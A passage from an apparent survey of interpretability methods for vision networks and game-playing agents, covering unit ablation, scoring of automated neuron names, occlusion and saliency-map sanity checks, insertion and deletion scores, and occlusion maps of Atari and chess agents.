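(mean activation on the class − mean activation on other images) / (sum of the two means)

and found that it poorly predicted how much overall accuracy fell when they removed a unit. The index itself can mislead. Gale and colleagues found a unit with a selectivity of 0.94 for a class that supplied only 11 of its top 100 images. A unit that is active on a single image would score a perfect 1.

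In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) confirmed the finding for overall accuracy but got a different result for individual classes. When they removed a unit that responds to beds from a scene classifier, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. With 365 classes, a 23-point drop in one lowers the average by only 0.06 points. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the fifth layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

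Choosing the worst-hit of 365 classes exaggerates the effect of removing a unit, since some class will do badly by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore also removed random combinations of units, and the damage was less concentrated on particular classes. They then trained a simple model to predict which class would suffer most from a unit's removal, using only the unit's IoU scores. It was right for 39 percent of units in networks it wasn't trained on, so the IoU scores contain information about a unit's function even where its best-matching label is doubtful.

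In the VGG-16 scene classifier, the four units that mattered most for ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. When Bau and colleagues removed all four, balanced accuracy on ski resorts fell from 81.4 to 64.0 percent. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5 percent, close to the chance level of 50. Overall accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The classifier therefore gets much of its evidence for ski resorts from units that are not themselves ski resort detectors.

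Ablation can understate a unit's role when other units carry the same information. Leavitt and Morcos raise this problem in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) and add that ablation can't show whether a network needed to learn selective units at all. To test this, they trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), they report that the networks didn't need class selectivity and suggest that selectivity in single units may be a "red herring". *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that class selectivity does matter in the first epochs (passes through the training data). These results don't contradict the ablation of the bed unit, because a network that could have managed without such a unit may still rely on the one it has.

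### Scoring the names

Automated systems can now name thousands of units, so the choice of score matters more than it did in 2014. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) illustrate the problem of choosing a score using a unit that is active on pets and a dataset of six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Name | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
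| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The table uses the definitions given above. Oikarinen and colleagues swap the words "precision" and "recall", because they treat the unit's activity as the truth and the name as the prediction. Precision can't distinguish "pet" from the overly general "animal", and recall can't distinguish it from the overly specific "dog" and "cat". Asking people whether a name fits the top images measures only precision.

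They turned this into two tests for 18 scoring methods. One deletes half of a correct concept's labels at random, and the other adds as many wrong labels as there were correct ones. A sound score should fall in both tests. Only five methods passed both: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1-score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve. Network Dissection uses IoU, so its score passes, but that doesn't justify its 0.04 threshold.

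Most failures came from rare concepts. AUC, for example, is the chance that a random image with the concept activates the unit more than a random image without it. If a unit is active on 10 images out of 10,000 and a name covers only five of them, 9,990 of the 9,995 images the name doesn't cover are inactive, so the AUC is still above 0.999. AUC is one of the two scores in the CoSy benchmark, and Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that neither score passes both tests. That helps explain why LINE's names did so well on CoSy but correlated so weakly with activations on real images.

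Correlation requires labels for all kinds of images, which is expensive. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate that having people check one name against a full dataset would cost about $600. Their raters were also wrong about 13 percent of the time, which would produce about 1,300 false sightings in a set of 10,000 images where only 17 show monarchs. The researchers reduced the cost to 72 cents per name by choosing the most informative images and combining the raters' answers with a model's estimates.

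They used this method to score 1,000 names from five naming systems. The average correlation ranged from 0.12 to 0.19, depending on the system. The butterfly unit in the table above, unit 1199, would have a correlation of about 0.10 with "monarch" if we counted its activation only as on or off. By this measure, the typical automatic name fits its unit only a little better than "monarch" fits unit 1199.

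The best system, Linear Explanations, was the only one designed to fit the whole range of activations rather than just the highest. It can also describe a unit as a weighted sum, such as 2.7 × dog + 1.5 × cat. In a test on a ResNet-50, where a model instead of people judged the images, a version that used an average of 4.4 concepts per unit raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.29. Part of the poor fit therefore comes from giving each unit only one name.

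Better names also require better comparison images. In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) describe a carton unit that an automated system could name "cat", because cats often sit in boxes, and a spiderweb unit that it could name "spider". For each image that activates a unit most strongly, they find the most similar image on which the unit's activation is below average. A model then describes what appears only in the strongly activating images. They report that the resulting names are more specific and fit the units better. But the method can separate spiders from webs only if the dataset includes spiders without webs.

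## How can a claimed link between a unit and image content be tested?

Automatically generated names for units correlate only weakly with the units' activations on ordinary images, so a plausible name doesn't prove a link. A more demanding test is to predict how an intervention will change a unit's activation. If a unit responds to dogs' heads, then in a photo of a dog on a lawn, covering the head should lower the activation more than covering the lawn.

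### Predicting what an occluder will do

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, turned this idea into an experiment. They tested the common belief that feature visualizations, which are images optimised to raise one unit's activation, isolate the feature that causes the response. Photographs make that feature harder to identify because, for example, photographs of dogs nearly always show eyes and faces together. If the belief is correct, people who have seen feature visualizations should be good at predicting which occluder lowers the unit's activation more.

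They drew 18 channels at random from InceptionV1, two from each of nine layers, and recorded each channel's mean activation. For each trial, they took a photograph that strongly activates the channel and placed a 90 by 90 pixel square at every possible position in turn, filled with the average colour of the pixels it hid. They kept the two copies with the lowest and highest activation. A participant then had to choose the copy that activates the channel more, so guessing would be right half the time. The five groups of participants differed only in the reference images they saw beside the question.

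| Reference images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Nine optimised images | 67–68% |
| Nine photographs with high activation | 66–67% |
| Five such photographs and four optimised images | 66–67% |
| Nine such photographs, blurred except for the most important patch | 66–67% |

The experiment involved 323 crowdworkers, and the analysis used 50 from each group who had passed the attention checks. The margins of error are 3 to 5 points, so only the group without references differs reliably from the others. Two of the researchers took the test as experts and scored only 1 to 6 points higher, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the low scores.

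*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives a formula for what such an experiment measures:

utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

For the optimised images, this is about 0.67 − 0.60 = 0.07. Even this gain may be an overestimate, because two rules that ignore the unit reached 63 percent. One picks the copy in which the square hides the more uniform region, such as blue sky, and the other picks the copy that leaves more of the main object visible. Compared with these rules, the optimised images improved people's accuracy by about 4 points.

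The result is good evidence against the belief that optimised images reveal causes better than photographs do, but weaker evidence about the units. A participant can fail because the unit has no preference that a person could name, or because nine pictures don't convey the preference it has. The square covers 16 percent of the image, so it often hides several things at once. Accuracy also tended to rise with the difference in activation between the two copies, so some errors came from trials where the square's position made little difference to the activation. Accuracy varied widely around the average, and people did very well on a few channels and clearly worse than chance on one.

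Zimmermann and colleagues checked whether the squares made the photographs too unnatural for the network. In 97.8 percent of cases, the network's five most probable classes with and without the squares overlapped. This is some evidence that the squares didn't disrupt the network's predictions, but a square's edges can change a channel's activation without changing the predictions.

### Larger models, automatic scores and a shortcut

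Later studies by the same group dropped the occluder and returned to an easier task they had used before. The participant sees nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that hardly activate it, then picks which of two new photographs activates it more. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, gave this task to more than 1,900 people, covering 767 units in nine models. With photographs as references, accuracy was about 80 percent for every model. It did not improve with more parameters or more training data, and it was slightly lower for the newest designs than for GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) from 2014.

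The 80 percent accuracy depends on extreme images. The two new photographs were initially those with the highest and lowest activations in the dataset. When the researchers used less extreme ones, from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, accuracy dropped sharply. With optimised images as references, it fell almost to chance. Seeing only the images that activate a unit most strongly apparently teaches a person little about its behaviour just below that peak. This fits the case of the monarch unit, which was also active for tens of thousands of other images.

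Human trials are expensive. Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would have cost about $25,000. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two images look to people. Their *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* computes for each new photograph q

Δ(q) = mean similarity to the strongly activating images − mean similarity to the weakly activating ones

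The estimated probability of a correct choice rises with the gap between Δ for the truly activating photograph and Δ for the other one. A unit's score is the average of this probability over 20 pairs. The score correlated at 0.80 with the human results for single units, close to the maximum of 0.82 that noise in the human data allows. The researchers also used the score to pick the 42 untested units predicted to be easiest and the 42 predicted to be hardest in each of two networks, and results from new participants confirmed the prediction.

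They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. GoogLeNet scored as the most interpretable, and more accurate classifiers tended to score lower. A high score means that a unit's top images resemble one another, but it doesn't show why they activate the unit. If all of them show a dog on grass, a participant or a program can match a new dog on grass without knowing whether the dog or the grass activates the unit. The occlusion task prevents such matching because both copies come from the same photograph.

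The two-image task has another shortcut. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of the unit's range, which carry almost no information about what excites it. Participants still scored 60.0 percent on a ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent on a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a set of small patches), where guessing would give 50 percent. They probably did this by ruling out the photograph that resembled the weakly activating images. In the 2023 study, participants scored 83 percent on the ResNet-50 and 80 percent on the transformer. Subtracting the new baselines reverses that order, with gains of 23 points for the ResNet-50 and about 26 for the transformer.

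Colin and colleagues therefore designed two tasks without a wrong answer to rule out. Participants study a feature's top images with heat maps, then either click where it will be active in a new photograph or describe it in words. The researchers used SAE features from six vision transformers. A click scores

s = 0.5 × p / m if p is below m, and 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) / (1 − m) otherwise

where p is the share of the heat map's pixels with values no higher than the clicked one, and m is the same share for the map's mean value. A click at the mean scores 0.5, which they treat as chance. A random click, however, averages 0.75 − 0.5m. If a feature is active in one small spot and its mean lies at the 80th percentile, that is 0.35. So the baseline still varies between features, though it puts sharply localised features at a disadvantage, and models with such features scored best anyway.

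A transformer trained on labelled images scored 86 out of 100 on the clicking task, while four transformers of the same size trained in other ways scored between 71 and 80. The task scores clicks against a RISE map, so an error in the map counts as a human error. A second masking method gave broadly the same order of models. Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, since they felt surest about the features of DINOv2, the model on which their clicks were least accurate.

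*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment with 174 people in which a transformer's units were harder to predict than those of two convolutional networks. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes automatic measures of how clear a theme a unit's example images share and whether they show several unrelated themes, and compares these measures with people's ratings. Neither replaces the 2021 design as a test of causes in hidden units, and no later study covered here repeats that design on a newer network.

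### Randomising the network

Computational tests avoid the cost of participants. Researchers need some way to choose between maps because explanations of the same prediction can differ. Sarpong and Commey cite a study of six methods in which the median rank correlation between two such explanations was below 0.5.

A minimal requirement is that a map should depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this in two ways:

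- **Random weights.** They replaced the weights of the top layer with random numbers, recomputed the map, and continued downwards layer by layer. If the map hardly changes, it can't be explaining the trained network.
- **Random labels.** They shuffled the labels of the training images and trained the same architecture until it had memorised more than 95 percent of them. A map that looks the same for this network and a properly trained one doesn't depend on the relation between images and labels.

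When the weights were made random, maps of the plain gradient changed, as they should, and so did those of Grad-CAM, which weights the last convolutional layer's activation maps by their gradients. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which developed from Zeiler and Fergus's deconvolution, barely changed. According to theoretical work that Adebayo and colleagues mention, Guided Backpropagation and deconvolution both partly reconstruct the input image. This is a reason not to trust a deconvolution picture just because it looks convincing.

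Looking at the maps was not enough to catch the failures. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the trained weights in several layers had been replaced, although the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced pictures much like those of some explanation methods.

These experiments explained class scores. Randomising the layers above a hidden unit can't affect its activation, so to test a hidden unit, the researcher has to randomise its own layer and those below. An occlusion map will then almost certainly change, since it comes from running the network, but it may still peak over the dog. Random filters also respond to contrast, and a dog on a lawn has more contrast than the grass. A map from an untrained copy is therefore a useful control, and a peak that appears in both maps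 is poor evidence of a learned dog feature.

Passing the randomisation test is weak evidence that a map is faithful. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that pure noise passes easily, because two noise maps have almost nothing in common. Failing is not conclusive either, because a faithful map can stay partly the same. If the lower layers, which are left untouched, don't respond to a smooth lake, randomising the layers above them cannot make the lake affect the output, so a faithful map should leave it blank both before and after. In networks with skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, even the class scores partly survive randomisation. Binder and colleagues also found that Guided Backpropagation did better than several gradient methods in a test that blurs image regions, although it ranked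 below them under randomisation.

Random controls for hidden units have mostly tested interpretability scores rather than maps. In the 2024 work, an untrained ResNet-50 scored above chance, apparently because many of its units respond to colour. So a unit can have a recognisable theme without having learned anything. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights and in many settings got scores similar to those for trained models. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead randomised the SAE itself on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Some of the trained features showed clearer themes, but at two of the four layers many remained ambiguous.

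Automatic scores can also have shortcuts, as *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) warns about evaluation data for language models. Testing an untrained network is an easy way to find out how high a score can go without learned features. *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026) includes an untrained network in its experiment, where people match groups of 24 images that activate a channel strongly or weakly.

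### Inserting and deleting pixels

Insertion and deletion scores measure whether the regions a map ranks highest have the most effect. *Poly-CAM* (2022) credits their usual form to Petsiuk and colleagues, who introduced RISE. For deletion, a program removes pixels from the photograph, from most to least important, and records the class probability after each step. For insertion, it starts from a black, grey or heavily blurred image and adds the pixels in the same order. Each score is the area under the resulting curve. A good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

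The same procedure works for a hidden unit if the program records the activation. Take the two units from before, one active when either an eye or a snout is visible and the other only when both are. Suppose the image has four equal regions, and two maps rank them differently. With the activation scaled from 0 to 1, the areas are:

| Unit needs | Order of regions | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
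|---|---|---|---|
| Eye or snout | Snout, eye, grass, sky | 0.875 | 0.375 |
| Eye or snout | Snout, grass, sky, eye | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Eye and snout | Snout, eye, grass, sky | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| Eye and snout | Snout, grass, sky, eye | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The first order is right for both units, since grass and sky affect neither. Insertion can't distinguish the two maps for the unit that needs only one part, because the snout alone restores the full activation. Deletion can't distinguish them for the unit that needs both parts, because removing the snout alone silences it. Redundancy and interaction may therefore be one reason the two scores disagree in practice. In *EvalAttAI* (2023), methods that did well on deletion did badly on insertion, and vice versa.

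The more basic flaw is that deletion is itself a form of occlusion and shares its artefacts. If a researcher makes a map with grey squares and then scores it by replacing pixels with grey, an artefact of the grey will appear in both and look like confirmation. Scoring the map with a different fill, such as blur or generated background, partly fixes this. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) adds that the score depends on the fill, the masking method and the step size. In its experiments, which optimise maps for a high insertion score, the score can stay high even when the network reaches its answer through different internal features.

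Both scores remain standard for class maps, and *Learn to Rank* (2026) uses them to compare methods on a vision transformer. Researchers have also applied such tests to agents that play Atari games. Hidden units have received less attention, but in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) inserted patches into a blank image and recorded the activation of SAE features in CLIP. In a transformer, every position can draw on information from the whole image, so a feature may be active at one position because of content elsewhere. Han and colleagues therefore ranked the patches in two ways, by the feature's activation at each position and by tracing the activation back to the input. Inserting patches in the traced order restored the activation faster at every layer they compared. This is direct evidence that a feature's activation map can be misleading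 about which content activates it, although the blank background carries the usual risk of artefacts.

### Retraining on masked images

Masked images differ from the images a network was trained on, and retraining addresses this problem. Sara Hooker and colleagues introduced the best-known version, ROAR (remove and retrain), in 2019. They removed the pixels that a method ranked highest from every training and test image, trained a new network on the masked images and measured its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on masked images, a drop in accuracy should mean that the removed pixels contained useful information. Several popular gradient methods did no better than removing pixels at random.

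After retraining, the test no longer examines the original network. A classifier that relied on snow to recognise huskies may learn to use their ears once the snow is removed. Its accuracy will then stay high even though the map correctly identified the snow as important to the original network. The outline of the removed area can also reveal the class. If the method always removes a dog-shaped region from images of dogs, the retrained network can learn to recognise dogs by that outline.

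ROAR measures class accuracy after retraining and has no direct equivalent for a hidden unit, because the channel with the same number may respond to something different in the retrained network. A researcher could instead train a second network to predict the original unit's activation from masked images. This would show whether the remaining pixels still contain the relevant information, but not whether the original unit uses them.

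### Planting a known cause

None of the tests so far compare a method's result with a known correct answer. To make that comparison possible, researchers can build a unit whose cause of activation they know, or add a marker such as a small yellow square to every training image of one class and confirm that the trained network relies on it. A good method should then identify the cause without using that information.

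Rott Shaham and colleagues built artificial units for MAIA, and Li and colleagues built two-attribute detectors for SAIA, as tests of this kind for single units. They showed that SAIA struggles when either of two attributes can activate a unit, which no score on real units would have revealed. The eye-or-snout unit exposes the same weakness in the sliding-patch method.

A planted cause is usually cleaner than anything a network learns, so a method's failure on a planted unit is more informative than its success. If the cause is planted through the training data, the network may also have learned to use it only partly, so a map with a faint response at the yellow square could be correct.

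A pixel-level outline of an object records where the object is, which may not be the part of the image the network uses. Some researchers use outlines in place of a planted cause and count a map as good if it falls inside the outline of, say, a dog. If the network relies on the lawn around the dog, an accurate map would highlight the lawn and fail this test.

### Checking on new images

A simpler safeguard for any claim about a unit is to write down the claim and a prediction, then test both on images that weren't used to form them. The 2021 experiment, for instance, never used the same photograph as both a reference and a question for the same unit.

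The choice of new images matters more than their number. More top-activating images mostly repeat the old evidence. Images from the middle and bottom of the unit's activation range can show that the claim is too broad or too narrow, as Zimmermann and colleagues found when they used images with less extreme activations. For a claimed dog-head unit, a useful set would include dogs seen from behind, heads of other animals and lawns without dogs, along with a prediction of how the images will rank by activation.

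New images from the same dataset tend to have the same coincidental pairings of features, such as dogs with fur. To tell whether a unit responds to dogs or to fur, a researcher may need an image of a hairless dog or a fur coat, and may have to generate or edit one. This check works as easily on hidden units as on class scores, and it needs no special method beyond recording the activation.

### Ablation

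Everything so far concerns what drives a unit. Ablation tests the separate claim that the unit matters downstream. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) recommends suppressing features to test hypotheses about them, and compares this to experiments that establish what a gene does.

A careful ablation starts with a prediction, such as that removing the dog-head unit will lower accuracy on dog breeds but not on vehicles. The researcher then fixes the unit's activation at some value, runs the network on many images and compares accuracy class by class. The choice of value matters, much like the choice of fill in occlusion. Zero is suitable for a unit that is usually inactive. But if a unit's activation is normally around 4, zero is off-distribution for the layers above, and accuracy may fall for that reason. Fixing the unit at its average over the dataset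 avoids this problem while still removing what it adds about a particular image. Removing other units with similar activations provides a comparison.

Researchers can also combine ablation with occlusion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that covering a dog's snout lowers the score for "beagle" from 8 to 5. The researcher keeps the snout covered but sets the dog unit back to its activation from the uncovered photograph, and the score rises to 6. One of the three lost points therefore passes through this unit, and the other two pass through other parts of the network. Neither test gives this result alone, because occlusion doesn't show which units carry the effect and ablation doesn't show which image content causes it.

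Removing a unit may have little effect if other units do the same job, and even a large effect doesn't confirm that the unit's label is correct. For example, removing a unit labeled "dog" would lower accuracy on beagles whether the unit responds to heads, fur or the lawns on which beagles tend to stand. Researchers have also used a related intervention, editing weights, on an agent that plays the video game CoinRun.

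### Comparing maps with human gaze

Some researchers validate heat maps by comparing them with recordings of where people look. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* treats eye-tracking data as the ground truth for class maps from three kinds of network, using pictures of birds, chest X-rays and faces. It turns each map and each gaze recording into a distribution that adds up to 1, then compares them with three measures. The level of agreement depends on the measure. For one architecture, the maps covered nearly the same area as people's gaze on natural images, but the strengths of the two hardly correlated.

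Agreement with human gaze shows that a map is plausible, meaning that it highlights what a person would consider relevant. A map is faithful if it highlights what the network actually uses, which may be different. For the classifier that recognises huskies by snow, a faithful map marks the snow and agrees poorly with gaze, because people look at the dog. A program that predicts human gaze would produce a map with excellent agreement for any classifier, without running the classifier.

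One of the simple rules in the 2021 occlusion experiment used a program that predicts where people look. The rule chose the copy in which the square hid the part people were less likely to look at, and it agreed with the participants' choices better than any other rule did. Because the participants were often wrong about the unit, this agreement fits better with the idea that people who don't know what drives a unit choose based on what draws their own attention. It fits less well with Zimmermann and colleagues' suggestion that the network may have learned to respond to the important part of the image.

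Colin and colleagues also tested whether interpretability was related to the overlap between the regions a model used and those people attended to. Across their six models, this overlap had a rank correlation of only 0.14 with accuracy on the clicking task, though six models are too few to rule out a moderate relation. Still, a network can rely on the same part of the image as a person and represent it in a way the person can't predict. The comparison makes even less sense for a hidden unit, because most units don't serve to detect the main object. A unit that responds to grass behind the dog is working correctly even if its map doesn't overlap with the viewer's gaze.

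## What do occlusion maps show about the decisions of game-playing agents?

An agent that plays a video game turns each screen image into an action. The best-known occlusion maps of such agents are in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* by Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018). They trained networks by reinforcement learning, in which an agent plays many games and adjusts its weights to collect more reward.

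Each frame enters the network as an 80 by 80 greyscale image. It passes through four convolutional layers and a layer with a memory of earlier frames, then reaches the output neurons. Each possible action has one output, and together these give the policy, the agent's probabilities over actions. Another output gives the value function, the agent's estimate of future reward. In Pong, the value should rise when the ball is about to get past the opponent.

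Each output is a single neuron, so researchers can measure it like any other unit.

### A local blur instead of a grey square

To avoid the edges and colours that a grey square adds, Greydanus and colleagues blurred a small area instead:

I′ = (1 − M) × I + M × B

Here I is the current frame, B is a blurred copy of it, and M is a soft-edged spot centred on the chosen pixel. At the centre of the spot the blurred copy replaces the frame, and about 10 pixels away the frame is nearly unchanged. They then computed one score for the policy and one for the value:

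S(policy) = ½ Σ (uₐ − u′ₐ)²

S(value) = ½ (V − V′)²

V is the value, and uₐ is the network's raw score for action a, before it converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose the scores for up, stay and down are 3, 1 and 0, and blurring the ball changes them to 1, 1 and 2. The policy score is ½ × (4 + 0 + 4) = 4. If the value falls from 5 to 4, the value score is 0.5. Blurring at every fifth pixel takes 16 × 16 = 256 runs of the network per frame, plus one for the unblurred frame.

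Squaring hides whether the blurred content favoured the agent's action or counted against it. The policy score can also be high when the policy hasn't changed. If a blur raised all three raw scores by 2, the policy score would be ½ × (2² + 2² + 2²) = 6, but the probabilities would stay the same because every raw score rose by the same amount. Greydanus and colleagues used raw scores because these gave sharper maps.

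The maps come from blurring only the newest frame and leaving the agent's memory of earlier frames intact. They therefore show what the newest frame contributes to the agent's decisions, which may not be everything the agent relies on.

### Stories from six games

Three of the agents, for Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, played better than the human baseline. The Pong agent won more than 95 percent of the time, often with a shot that the built-in opponent couldn't return. While the agent prepared this shot, the policy map highlighted little except the agent's paddle and did not highlight the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of actions that works because the game is deterministic. The maps are consistent with this explanation, but also with the agent tracking the ball from memory. Blurring the ball also leaves its centre in the same place,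 so the agent may still have been able to locate it.

In Breakout, a player can dig a tunnel through the wall of bricks so that the ball bounces around above it. The value map suddenly highlighted the far left of the wall and kept highlighting it for about 70 frames, which Greydanus and colleagues described as a "tunneling mode". In Space Invaders, the policy map highlighted an alien before the agent shot at it, which they interpreted as aiming.

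The other three agents played worse than people, and the maps suggested why. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent's map didn't highlight the ghosts, and Greydanus and colleagues then noticed that being caught carried no penalty. In Frostbite, the map highlighted the goal at the top of the screen instead of the next platform. In the racing game Enduro, it highlighted distant mountains instead of a nearby car.

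### A planted hint and 31 students

Greydanus and colleagues also tested whether the maps could reveal agents' reliance on planted hints. They added pixels at the top of each frame that encoded the action to which a strong "expert" agent assigned the highest probability, and trained new agents to copy the expert. Control agents received random hint pixels, so they had to use the game itself. After 3 million frames, all the agents scored at or above the human baseline, and their play did not reveal which had used the hints. The maps clearly distinguished the two kinds of agent in all three games tested.

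Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, point out that this is the only case in which Greydanus and colleagues verified a map. It is also an easy case, because the hint never moves and by itself specifies the right action. Finding the hint doesn't show that the maps can explain how an agent combines information about a ball, a paddle and a wall.

Greydanus and colleagues then showed 31 students videos of the two kinds of agent playing Breakout, first without maps and then with them, and asked which agent had the more robust strategy.

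| Answer | Video only | Video with maps |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that used the hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Control agent | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

After seeing the maps, seven more students chose the correct answer, the control agent. When asked what the other agent mainly used, 68 percent of students named the ball before seeing the maps, and 68 percent named the hint pixels afterwards. All the students watched the plain videos first, so a second viewing may explain part of the improvement.

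### Scoring the effect on one action

The policy score adds up changes to every action, so it can highlight content that has little to do with the action the agent took. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with chess, removing one piece at a time instead of blurring pixels. In one example, White wins material by moving a bishop to b6. Removing White's queen makes all of White's moves worse, and removing a black pawn makes a different bishop move attractive. Older methods highlight both pieces, although neither explains the move to b6.

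Their method, SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution), uses Q-values, which estimate the future reward after each action. It first converts the Q-values into relative preferences and measures how much the preference for the chosen action â falls:

P(â) = exp(Q(â)) / Σ exp(Q(a))

Δp = P(â) before − P(â) after

This is the "specific" part. The "relevant" part, K, penalises changes in how the other actions compare with one another:

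K = 1 / (1 + D)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Here it compares the preferences among the other actions before and after the change. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two parts, which is low if either part is low:

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

In this example with invented numbers, the chosen move has a Q-value of 2 and two other moves have 0.

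| Piece removed | New Q-values (chosen move first) | Half the summed squared changes | Drop for the chosen move | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 0, −2, −2 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Knight that makes the move work | 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.62 |
| Pawn | 2, 2, 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.45 |

Summing over all moves ranks the queen first, and the drop for the chosen move doesn't separate the queen from the knight. SARFA gives the queen a score of zero. It is less successful with the pawn, because the relevance part lowers the pawn's score only from 0.48 to 0.45. This reduction can be larger when there are many alternative moves, as there usually are in chess.

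Puri and colleagues tested whether the maps help people. Forty club-level chess players solved 15 puzzles, either without a map or with one that explained the move chosen by Stockfish, a chess program.

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 77.5 s |
| SARFA | 72.4% | 67.0 s |
| Greydanus and colleagues' method | 40.8% | 71.0 s |
| Drop in the chosen action's Q-value | 24.6% | 102.3 s |

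Puri and colleagues write that the maps in the last row were marginally better than none, but by their own figures they were much worse. SARFA's maps also best matched the pieces that three expert players marked as important in 100 other puzzles. Maps score well on both tests if they resemble a good player's explanation of the move, but Stockfish could have found the move in another way.

Puri and colleagues also acknowledge that removing pieces can't show that an empty square matters, and that scoring each piece separately can miss pieces that can replace each other. But removing a piece is a cleaner intervention than blurring it, since it usually leaves a legal position. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), removing the pawn on g2 changed a network's policy, and switching off a single internal feature had nearly the same effect.

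### Turning the stories into predictions

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers had used saliency maps, the general name for heat maps that show which pixels matter. They found 46 claims about agents in 11 papers. Forty proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some could not be tested, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

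They therefore restated such stories in a fixed form: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. To test these claims, they used Toybox, a version of Atari games that lets researchers change the game state directly. Moving an enemy this way produces an ordinary game screen, unlike blurring, which produces one the game could never draw. They trained agents on Breakout and on Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, and made three kinds of map, including the kind made by Greydanus and colleagues.

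In Breakout, the occlusion map highlighted a tunnel in the bricks, but the highlight depended on location as well as on the tunnel. Moving the bricks to the left weakened it, and moving them to the right strengthened it. Mirroring the whole scene, including the ball and paddle, didn't reproduce it in the same form. The original map had suggested that the agent aims at tunnels, but in that case the highlight should have followed the tunnel when the bricks moved sideways. These results rule out a general rule of aiming at tunnels, though the agent could still have learned to aim at tunnels in one part of the wall.

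In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character, so the agent might have been using it to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues reset the score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down. The agent collected less reward when the score changed erratically, but the saliency of the score stayed close to its original pattern in every version. The maps correctly showed that the score affects the agent, but changes in saliency correlated only weakly with changes in reward across the versions (0.04 to 0.27), so the strength of the highlight poorly predicted how much a change would reduce reward.

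In Amidar, people saw a link between enemies' distance and their saliency that wasn't there. Enemies seemed to be more salient when they were close, as if the agent were watching for collisions, but Atrey and colleagues found no consistent relation between distance and saliency for the five enemies over 1,000 frames. One enemy did show the expected pattern, with a correlation of −0.28, but moving it closer or further away had almost no effect on its saliency.

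They concluded that saliency maps are a tool for exploring hypotheses and can't establish an explanation by themselves. The experiments support this for the explanations they tested, but they don't show that the maps misidentify which pixels affect the output. *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2022) similarly notes that when a prediction fails, either the map was wrong or a person misread it, and the experiment doesn't show which.

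### Five methods on four games

*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, the journal version of a 2021 preprint by Huber, Limmer and André, compares saliency maps without relying on human interpretation. Huber and colleagues trained agents on Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout with DQN, an algorithm that outputs Q-values, and tested five methods: plain occlusion, Greydanus and colleagues' blur, SARFA, RISE and LIME. LIME divides the image into irregular regions, hides random combinations of them and fits a simple model to the results.

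They first ran Adebayo and colleagues' random-weights test, starting with the output layer. Greydanus and colleagues' method did badly at this first step because its maps changed little when the output layer was randomized, although that layer determines which action the agent takes. Replacing the blur with a black patch didn't help, but scoring only the chosen action did.

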